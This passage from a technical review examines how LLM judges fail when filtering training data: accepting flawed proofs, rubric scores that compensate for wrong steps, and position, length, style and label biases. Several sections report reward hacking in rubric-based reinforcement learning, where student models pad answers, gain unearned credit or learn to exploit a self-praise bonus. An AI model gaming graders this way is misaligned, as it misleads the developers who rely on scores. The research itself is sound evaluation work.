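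False sentences had a less consistent effect. With false versions of all four sentences at the start, including one that gave an orbit as 100 days, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell further, to 47.6%. GPT-4o's was 23.4%, slightly higher than with the true sentences. For GPT-4o at least, the interruption seems to have mattered more than whether the sentences were true.

Surface features can also inflate a judge's measured accuracy, so a judge could score reasonably well on some sets of proofs while checking very little mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a crude rule for a public set of graded proofs. It rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle, accepts any other proof that contains a line of three hyphens, and rejects the rest. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning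 models, which write more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with hyphens.

### Missing steps

Written proofs always leave something out, and a judge has to decide which omissions are harmless. Suppose a tank starts with 60 litres and loses 5 litres a minute, and a trace contains only the line "after 8 minutes, 20 litres remain". A judge can easily work out 5 × 8 = 40 and 60 − 40 = 20 itself, and may then approve the trace based on a calculation that the trace does not contain.

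In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) read the explanations that judge models gave for accepting flawed proofs and found two common patterns. In one, the judge repeats the flawed step and declares it correct. In the other, it invents the missing argument and accepts the repaired proof without mentioning the gap. Their main examples come from GPT-OSS-120B, but they found both patterns across the models they tested. They do not report how often each one occurs.

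Judge models sometimes accept proofs that lack a large part of the argument. Pandit and colleagues examined ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge. It accepted a step that stated a general result after proving it for only one input. It also approved a proof by cases that dealt with one case and ignored another. The published examples don't show whether the judge filled in the missing argument itself or failed to detect the gap.

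Telling a judge to check for completeness helps but does not remove the problem. Petrov and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B to verify that each step followed from the problem, a previous step or a standard fact. Of the 200 sampled solutions, this judge and a check of the final answer together still accepted 10 that lacked an important step. Most of the 10 used a method that could plausibly have worked if completed, which may be why the gap was easy to overlook. The true number could be higher, because people inspected only the 17 cases where this combined filter and GPT-5.4 disagreed, and so would have missed any incomplete proof that both accepted.

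This kind of mistake matters for training data because the student model trains on the text with the step missing, without the argument the judge supplied.

### Better prompts and stricter checking

Some of these errors come from how developers prompt the judge. In tests by Mahdavi and colleagues, only 18.3% of the olympiad proofs that Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted with a general prompt were sound. A stricter prompt raised this to 57.6%, and the judge still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. On the 19 problems with numerical answers, however, the judge with the stricter prompt accepted only 16% of the solutions with the right answer, and 35% of the solutions it accepted had a wrong answer.

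Naik and colleagues found a similar trade-off in newer models. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of expert-graded proofs. With the same strict prompt, most judges accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on sound and on flawed proofs, fell by 27.3 percentage points at the high reasoning setting.

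Averaged over the prompts, the open models were at most about 10 points behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy. Almost all of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs. On average, the small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher and their false rejection rate only 1.1 points higher. To test whether they could see the errors, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the faults in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the faults in 108 of the proofs with the strictest single prompt, and in nearly all of them with a set of 12 prompts combined. GPT-5 Mini had identified the faults beforehand using reference solutions, and people checked only 15 of its 140 descriptions.

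One of these prompts uses the judge's tendency to fill gaps by instructing it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is more than trivial. For a tank trace that shows no working, the judge would write out the two calculations and then have to decide whether a sound solution should have included them.

A set of prompts that catches every error would also reject too many sound proofs, so the final method takes a vote. It runs a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are positive. On one of the three sets, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models scored with ordinary prompts. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. This is good evidence that small judges often don't use all the ability they have. However,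 the method still makes many errors and needs 12 calls per proof.

Repeating one prompt seems to help much less than using different prompts. GPT-OSS-20B's step-labelling score on Hard2Verify rose from 59.7 with low reasoning effort to 70.9 with high effort, but majority votes over up to 16 low-effort runs brought no meaningful gain. Five votes did not fix GPT-5's mistakes on the olympiad proofs either, probably because repeated runs tend to miss the same error, whereas different prompts direct the judge to different parts of the proof.

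Training the judge has had mixed results. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning to match human verdicts. With their default prompt, the share of accepted olympiad proofs that were sound rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. On problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. They suspect the judge became better calibrated and learned to notice missing justifications, but did not get better at mathematics.

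Asking for a verdict on every step helps some judges find errors but makes others worse at it. When Pandit and colleagues had judges label every step and took the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating errors rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Mahdavi and colleagues split proofs into steps and accepted a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often sound, but the judge rejected so many sound proofs that its overall accuracy fell. Long sound proofs are especially likely to be rejected under this rule, because they have more steps and one mistaken objection rejects the whole proof.

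More elaborate step checking gave better results on a small set of research-level proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an agent that writes out each step in more detail and lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from outside theorems and what is trivial. The agent can pass a step only if each outside theorem has a proof or a precise source and applies in that context. It runs a separate check to confirm any suspected error, and it rejects the proof if it makes no progress for five rounds.

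Sun tested the agent on 11 sound and 10 flawed proofs. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs but accepted only eight of the sound ones. Over three trials, GPT-5.4, reading each proof as a whole, accepted an average of 2.3 flawed proofs and rejected an average of 2.7 sound ones. A simpler method that read the proof one sentence at a time accepted one flawed proof and rejected two sound ones. This method and the agent each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so most of the improvement over GPT-5.4 may come from reading in small pieces.

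The agent's mistakes would suit a data filter better than those of the simpler methods, if the developer can accept losing sound examples. The agent wrongly rejected proofs because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one problem, it objected that a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, though experts in the field assume it does not. A filter this strict would remove proofs written for specialists more often than proofs that spell everything out.

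Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. A judge that accepts 26% of flawed proofs would still reject all 10 about one time in 20. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Gemini is suspected of having seen online discussions of these problems during training. If it had not, a single well-chosen question did better on this set than the whole step-by-step procedure.

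## How rubric scores hide serious faults

Combining a rubric's verdicts into one score can hide the most important verdict. A judge may notice that a step is wrong and mark the relevant criterion as unmet, yet the trace can still score well enough to enter the training data.

### How criteria compensate for one another

Most rubric scores are weighted sums. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical version:

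R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds the response meets it and 0 if not. The + sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The − sum covers undesirable features, which have negative weights and earn points when absent. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The table applies the formula to the faulty tank trace (5 × 8 = 30, then 60 − 30 = 20 litres) and to a sound trace with a poor layout and no unit.

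| Criterion | Weight | Faulty trace | Sound but untidy trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The unit is stated | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The working is shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The layout is clear | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each step follows | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 11 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 7/11 = 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter discards the sound trace and keeps the faulty one, even though the judge made no mistakes. The faulty trace passes because its points for the unit and layout make up for the wrong step.

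Failing one criterion guarantees rejection only if that criterion's share of the total weight is more than one minus the threshold. "Each step follows" has 27% of the weight but would need more than 30%. Raising its weight from 3 to 4 would be enough, because the faulty trace would then score 8/12, or 0.67. But no more than three criteria can each have over 30% of the weight, and real rubrics are often long. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per question, so an average criterion has about 4% of the weight, and failing it would guarantee rejection only if the threshold were above 0.96.

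A score threshold also means little without the exact scoring formula. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, subtracts points for undesirable features but gives none for avoiding them. For the same answers and verdicts, one untrained model scored 0.21 on HealthBench's formula and 0.47 on the formula above.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested compensation on real medical rubrics. The researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Removing the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, which is within the noise, since paraphrasing an answer changed its score by about one point. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the score by 0.3 points, and naming a relevant item without analysing it raised it by 7.3. An answer that lost its key recommendation but named another relevant item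 could therefore score higher than the original.

### Credit for unmet criteria

The scores in the tank example depend on every verdict being right. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two faults that can make a high score misleading. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. A better judge can fix only the first fault.

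Their study concerns reinforcement learning rather than filtering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini (a weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (a stronger one). Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, using 300 test questions in each field. The researchers then identified newly credited criteria, which the training judge had marked as unmet at the previous check but now marked as met. The table gives the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

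| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, so the student model was increasingly earning credit that the panel would not have given. HealthBench results support this reading. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gains to the end.

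The figures for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel may not be more accurate than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with labels from medical and science experts. On a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally, GPT-OSS-120B got about 80 in both fields, and the panel members got between 79 and 81. GPT-4o-mini got 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the 15–28% may therefore reflect a stricter reading by the panel rather than errors by GPT-OSS-120B.

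The researchers collected 53,447 cases of credit that the panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. This table illustrates the types using the tank problem.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | Gives the litres lost and the litres left | Only the litres left |
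| Unstated content counts as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the loss is multiplied by the time | The multiplication without an explanation |
| The right topic is enough | 29.4% | States that the tank loses 40 litres | "The tank loses 30 litres" |

In one of the original cases, a criterion asked for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge accepted several examples without explanations. In another, the judge found the required recommendation but ignored the missing reason for it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were almost the same.

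The grading prompt had already told the judges to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so an instruction alone does not prevent partial credit. Splitting the criterion is probably safer. If "gives the litres lost" and "gives the litres left" are separate criteria, an answer that gives only one figure cannot get credit for both.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether a judge's credit depends on the content of the response. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a particular criterion during training, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. The judges then scored the edited responses. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given to the intact responses, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content in place, the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting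 the required content therefore reduced the credit further, but both judges still gave most of it.

These figures are accurate only if GPT-5.5 deleted all the relevant content. Fan and Yoon's main example shows how the error can arise. A rubric for a question about check-ups after a heart procedure required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge counted this as asking.

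To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge score separately whether the response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. They also made other changes to the rubric and the reward, so we can't tell how much the separate scores contributed to the gains they report in medical accuracy.

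### What the rubric leaves out

Even with the stronger judge, training improved the rubric score, but judgments made without the rubrics did not show the same improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained medical model with those from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

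The panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 help explain the reversal. Without rubrics, the judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its overall rating was 1.02 points lower. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims and more errors.

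The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including desired content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things the answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a safety warning or clear language. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content, including 3.6% on whether the answer's statements were true. During training, the share of desired-content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

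This imbalance makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but can't foresee every way an answer might be false, misleading or padded. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, since they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

The judgments without rubrics are not neutral either. The prompt told judges to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they favour the original model. Judges can also disagree sharply when they have no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared a model trained on science rubrics with its untrained version. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. On medical questions both judges preferred the untrained model,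 so the evidence of a real decline is stronger there.

### Verifying criteria on agent traces

Rubrics are common for agent traces because a right or wrong result reveals little about how an agent got there. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how well 18 models judge whether a single criterion is met. Their benchmark has 1,615 criteria for research reports (average length 7,100 tokens) and 843 for traces of coding agents (average length 49,400 tokens). Two groups of people labelled every criterion as met or unmet and then resolved their disagreements. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models, averaged over four categories of criteria.

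| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models did about as well as the annotators, although the comparison somewhat favors the annotators because the final labels came from their own work. Coding traces were considerably harder than reports for most models. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge in the medical and science experiments, scored only 77.1 on coding traces. A judge adequate for short answers may therefore be a poor choice for filtering agent data.

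Many of the errors were partial matches, as in medicine and science. One rule required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and edited it without reading it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the rule as met because the agent already had the contents. Another criterion required similar tests to be merged into one parameterised test. GPT-5.4 detected that the agent had merged some of the tests but missed the repetitive ones that remained.

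Judges also made the opposite mistake of adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. When a judge filters training data, this kind of error discards good examples. The errors of the strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.

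Ordinary rubrics are probably harder to apply than these scores suggest, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or subjective, or that combined several independent conditions. Partial credit for compound criteria was the most common type of error in the medical and science experiments, and the benchmark gives judges far fewer chances to make it.

Checking several criteria in one call saves computation but can lower accuracy. On coding traces, five of the six judges tested lost between 15 and 35 points when they had to check four or five criteria at once. On research reports, the loss never exceeded 6.5 points. The loss is probably larger on coding traces because the evidence is spread over many tool calls, edits and failed attempts, and each criterion requires its own search.

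Taking three to five repeated votes improved most judges by only a few points on coding traces, and GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It gave the wrong verdict more often than not on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those, adding votes makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

A stricter prompt raised balanced accuracy on coding traces by 8.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 11.8 for Qwen3.5-27B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. Developers would need to test a prompt on the judge they plan to use. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly, can also affect verdicts on individual criteria.

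### Making some criteria compulsory

The simplest way to keep high scores on some criteria from offsetting a serious fault is to require a pass on the criteria that matter most. Some pipelines, such as the Interlock filter for office tasks, already require a pass on every criterion. This is safe only if the judge rarely fails a trace on a criterion that it meets.

A calculation with the tank rubric shows the trade-off. Suppose a judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the trace meets it, and its errors are independent. The sound trace meets all five criteria, and the faulty trace fails only "each step follows".

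| Rule | Sound traces accepted | Faulty traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.7 | 93% | 69% |
| All five criteria must pass | 59% | 7% |
| Score of at least 0.7, and "each step follows" must pass | 87% | 10% |

Making only the crucial criterion mandatory removes most of the faulty traces and few of the sound ones. The 10% error rate is optimistic for that criterion, because judges often miss wrong steps in hard mathematics. The rule at least rejects any trace in which the judge notices the error.

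*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a middle course called protocol-level rubrics. A model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, working out the diagnosis and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its full weight if the answer meets all of its criteria, and otherwise earns nothing:

R = Σₖ Wₖsₖ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and sₖ is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

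If the tank rubric groups the answer, working and steps together (total weight 7) and the unit and layout together (total weight 4), the faulty trace scores 4/11, or 0.36, down from 0.73. However, a sound trace that lacks only its unit also falls, from 9/11 to 7/11, which is below the old threshold of 0.7, so a developer who groups the criteria also has to choose a new threshold.

The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with reinforcement learning. They measured coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring.

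| How training combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in compulsory groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, which suggests length was not the main cause.

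Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This complicates Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the fault lies in what rubrics leave out, because nothing was added to the criteria. Omissions could still explain part of the loss, since about two thirds of it remained. Even with grouping, a high score in one group can offset a low score in another, and adding relevant material that nobody asked for still raised the score.

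A single overall score from a judge that read the whole checklist did as well as strict groups, as did a version that gave partial credit within each group. The results therefore do not show that strict groups are the best method. In all three methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own. On science questions, grouping or a single overall score recovered little, and only the rewritten groups made a clear difference. For writing, training on the weighted sum improved appropriateness, so compensation is not harmful everywhere.

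The edited clinical answers also show the risk of relying on groups alone. With the rewritten groups, adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points, compared with no loss under the weighted sum. But removing the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2 points, probably in part because many of the answers had already failed the group containing that recommendation and had no credit left to lose. A filter that must not accept answers without the key recommendation should make it a condition of acceptance.

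### Repairing a rubric before use

Compulsory groups do not help if no criterion covers the fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps by attacking a rubric before anyone uses it. The procedure works in rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a bad response that it expects to meet every criterion, and names the defect.
2. The judge scores the response. The attack continues only if the response gets full marks.
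3. A separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A repairing model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The revision stands if the bad response now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. For a tank rubric that checks only the answer, the unit and visible working, the attacker could submit two wrong calculations, 5 × 8 = 30 and 60 − 30 = 20. The repair would then add a criterion like "every calculation is correct". In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the second claim.

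Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured rubric quality with pairs of responses, one known to be better than the other. GPT-4.1-mini scored both responses with the rubric, and the pair counted as correct if the better one scored higher. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1% with rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly, 77.1% after attack and repair, and 74.0% with the best competing method. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

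Both the concrete response and the intent to deceive seem to matter. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, possibly because some imagined defects led to criteria that penalised good responses. When it wrote responses to fit the rubric without trying to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

The gains varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. On the JudgeBench test sets, attack and repair raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but GLM-5.1's only from 85.4% to 86.3%. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. If the judge that confirms the defects cannot detect that a step is wrong, the attack does not count and the gap stays in the rubric.

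### Dropping criteria at random

In reinforcement learning, a rubric that never changes gives the student model a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

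The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to test them periodically. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

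Random dropping mostly slows the decline after the peak. It barely changed the best medical score (31.5% with dropping, 31.2% without), and in science the difference was 2.3 points. Stopping at the peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropping, though finding the peak requires tests with a stronger judge. Even with dropping, GPT-4o-mini credited 37.2% of the medical criteria without the stronger judge's agreement, compared with 40.4% before. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

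Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If a rubric asks for the same thing three times and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the late scores worse than doing nothing (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine).

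### What applies to a one-off filter

In reinforcement learning, the student model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, whereas it has no chance to do so when the judge only filters the data once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise to a judge's score. In six of eight experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after ordinary rubric training.

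The student model took between 68 and 478 training steps to begin exploiting the bonus, and in two experiments it never did. The researchers suspect the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those two for the model to find it. A one-off filter with the same bias could only favour self-praise that was already in the examples. The rise in rejected credit from 39% to 65% and the fall in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 therefore don't predict what a filter would let through.

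Training on a fixed set of answers can have the opposite effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning the same model on answers released with the medical rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. This compares two training methods and does not test a rubric filter, but it shows that the medical data did not cause the collapse.

The judge's mistakes on single criteria do carry over to a filter, because they occur before any training. At that point, by the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 4.8%. On a similar set of medical questions, the untrained model's answers met about 29% of the criteria. Together, these figures suggest that roughly three in ten of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong, and one in six of GPT-OSS-120B's.

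Compensation and omissions also carry over to filtering, because they come from the rubric and the formula. The tests with edited clinical answers, deleted content and response pairs involved no training on the scores they measured, so they are the best guide for a filter. Attack and repair should help a filter for the same reason, as should compulsory criteria. Randomly dropping criteria should not help, because its benefit comes from changing the target over many training steps. In a single pass over the tank data, dropping "each step follows" would give the faulty trace full marks.

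The difference between the two uses shrinks if the generator can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that putting the medical criteria in the untrained model's prompt raised the panel's average score for its answers from 0.25 to 0.75. A developer who does this to get more examples through the filter may get better answers, but the rubric is then no longer an independent test of them. The difference also shrinks if the developer uses best-of-N selection or repeats the cycle of filtering and training, since both select more strongly for high scores.

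## Systematic biases of judge models

Irrelevant factors can bias a judge model's verdict even when its rubric is complete and it can check every step. In a data filter, this bias can do more harm than random errors of the same size because it shifts the accepted examples in one direction.

The table lists seven biases, a test that isolates each one, and what a filter with that bias would tend to keep.

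| Bias | Test | What the filter would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of two answers | Whichever trace comes first (or last) |
| Length | Pad an answer without adding content | The faulty tank trace with every sum stated twice |
| Style | Present the same content as plain prose and with formatting | The faulty trace with headings and bold type |
| Author and date cues | Swap the labels on two answers | The faulty trace with the label "written by an expert" |
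| Leniency towards tidy work | Compare the judge's scores with experts' scores | Neat code that fails when it runs |
| Score before explanation | Ask for the same output in the opposite order | Traces that make a good first impression |
| Self-preference | Replace the judge's own answer with an equally good one from another model | The judge's own faulty traces |

Most of the evidence comes from judges used as graders, often to compare two answers. A filter that scores one record at a time has no position bias and may be less prone to some of the other biases.

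### Position

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had the small model Qwen3-4B compare pairs of answers in both orders in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Its verdict stayed the same for 83.4% of pairs when it answered directly and for 91.3% when it reasoned first. On a set of difficult chat questions, the figures were 72.8% and 80.0%. The judge's replies involved some random sampling, so a few verdicts would probably have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

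Larger judges seem to have little position bias on average. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured a position bias of at most 0.04, where zero means no preference. This is compatible with the results for Qwen3-4B, because a judge can give contradictory verdicts when the order changes without favouring either position overall.

Order matters most when two answers are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, in both orders, and recorded how often each judge picked a designated answer both times. Either answer could be the designated one, so doubling that rate estimates how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The estimate is 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for Kimi K2 Thinking and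 about 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The judges had to reply with a single letter, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

In training data, position bias affects preference pairs and any ranking built from comparisons. If a pipeline always lists the teacher model's answer first, the bias will consistently raise or lower the teacher's win rate. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie removes most of the bias but takes twice as many judge calls.

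### Length and formatting

Length bias is a preference for longer answers, regardless of what the extra text adds. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model expand the worse answer in each pair to about twice its length. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate as a judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and Mistral 7B's from 34.7% to 65.7%. When the researchers cut the padded answers back to roughly their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. This suggests that length caused the extra errors, although cutting an answer can also remove its ending, giving the judge a good reason to reject it.

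Whether a judge favours long or short answers varies by model. In Soumik's tests, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones (−0.12). A fixed penalty for length would reduce the bias in some judges and increase it in others. All five judges also preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they were not simply choosing the longer text.

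Recent judge models still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising physicians. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for the judge, the question and the model that wrote the answer. It is unclear how much of this is bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete and the physician review of these answers is unfinished.

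Formatting had a much larger effect than position in Soumik's comparison. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, and mostly favoured text in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose. A filter with this bias would discard good traces because they are in plain prose, and the student model would learn to format everything. Developers could reduce the problem by showing the judge a copy of each record with the markup removed.

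### Labels for author and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a sentence to each text saying who wrote it or when. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories twice, with these labels swapped the second time. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text in the pair.

| Judge and texts | Labels on the first and second text | First text chosen | After swapping the labels |
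|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 2025 and 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 2025 and 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, explanations | Expert and unknown | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human and language model | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human and language model | 83% | 61% |

A judge should not rate the same text lower when only its label changes, although a reader might reasonably distrust a factual explanation from 1950. Some of the other shifts were 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with only 100 pairs.

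Jayarao and colleagues tested similar cues on Qwen3-4B. When it judged without reasoning first, the model kept its verdict 86.6% of the time if the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, and 91.2% if the prompt named a supposed author. An irrelevant sentence about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter had a similar effect (89.2%). Some of these changes may therefore reflect the judge's instability more than a bias toward authority or popular opinion.

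Training records often carry fields for the source, the date and the name of the generator. A judge that sees those fields may score a trace higher when it is attributed to a well-known teacher model than when the same trace is attributed to an unknown one. Removing the fields from the judge's prompt has no downside.

### Leniency towards tidy work

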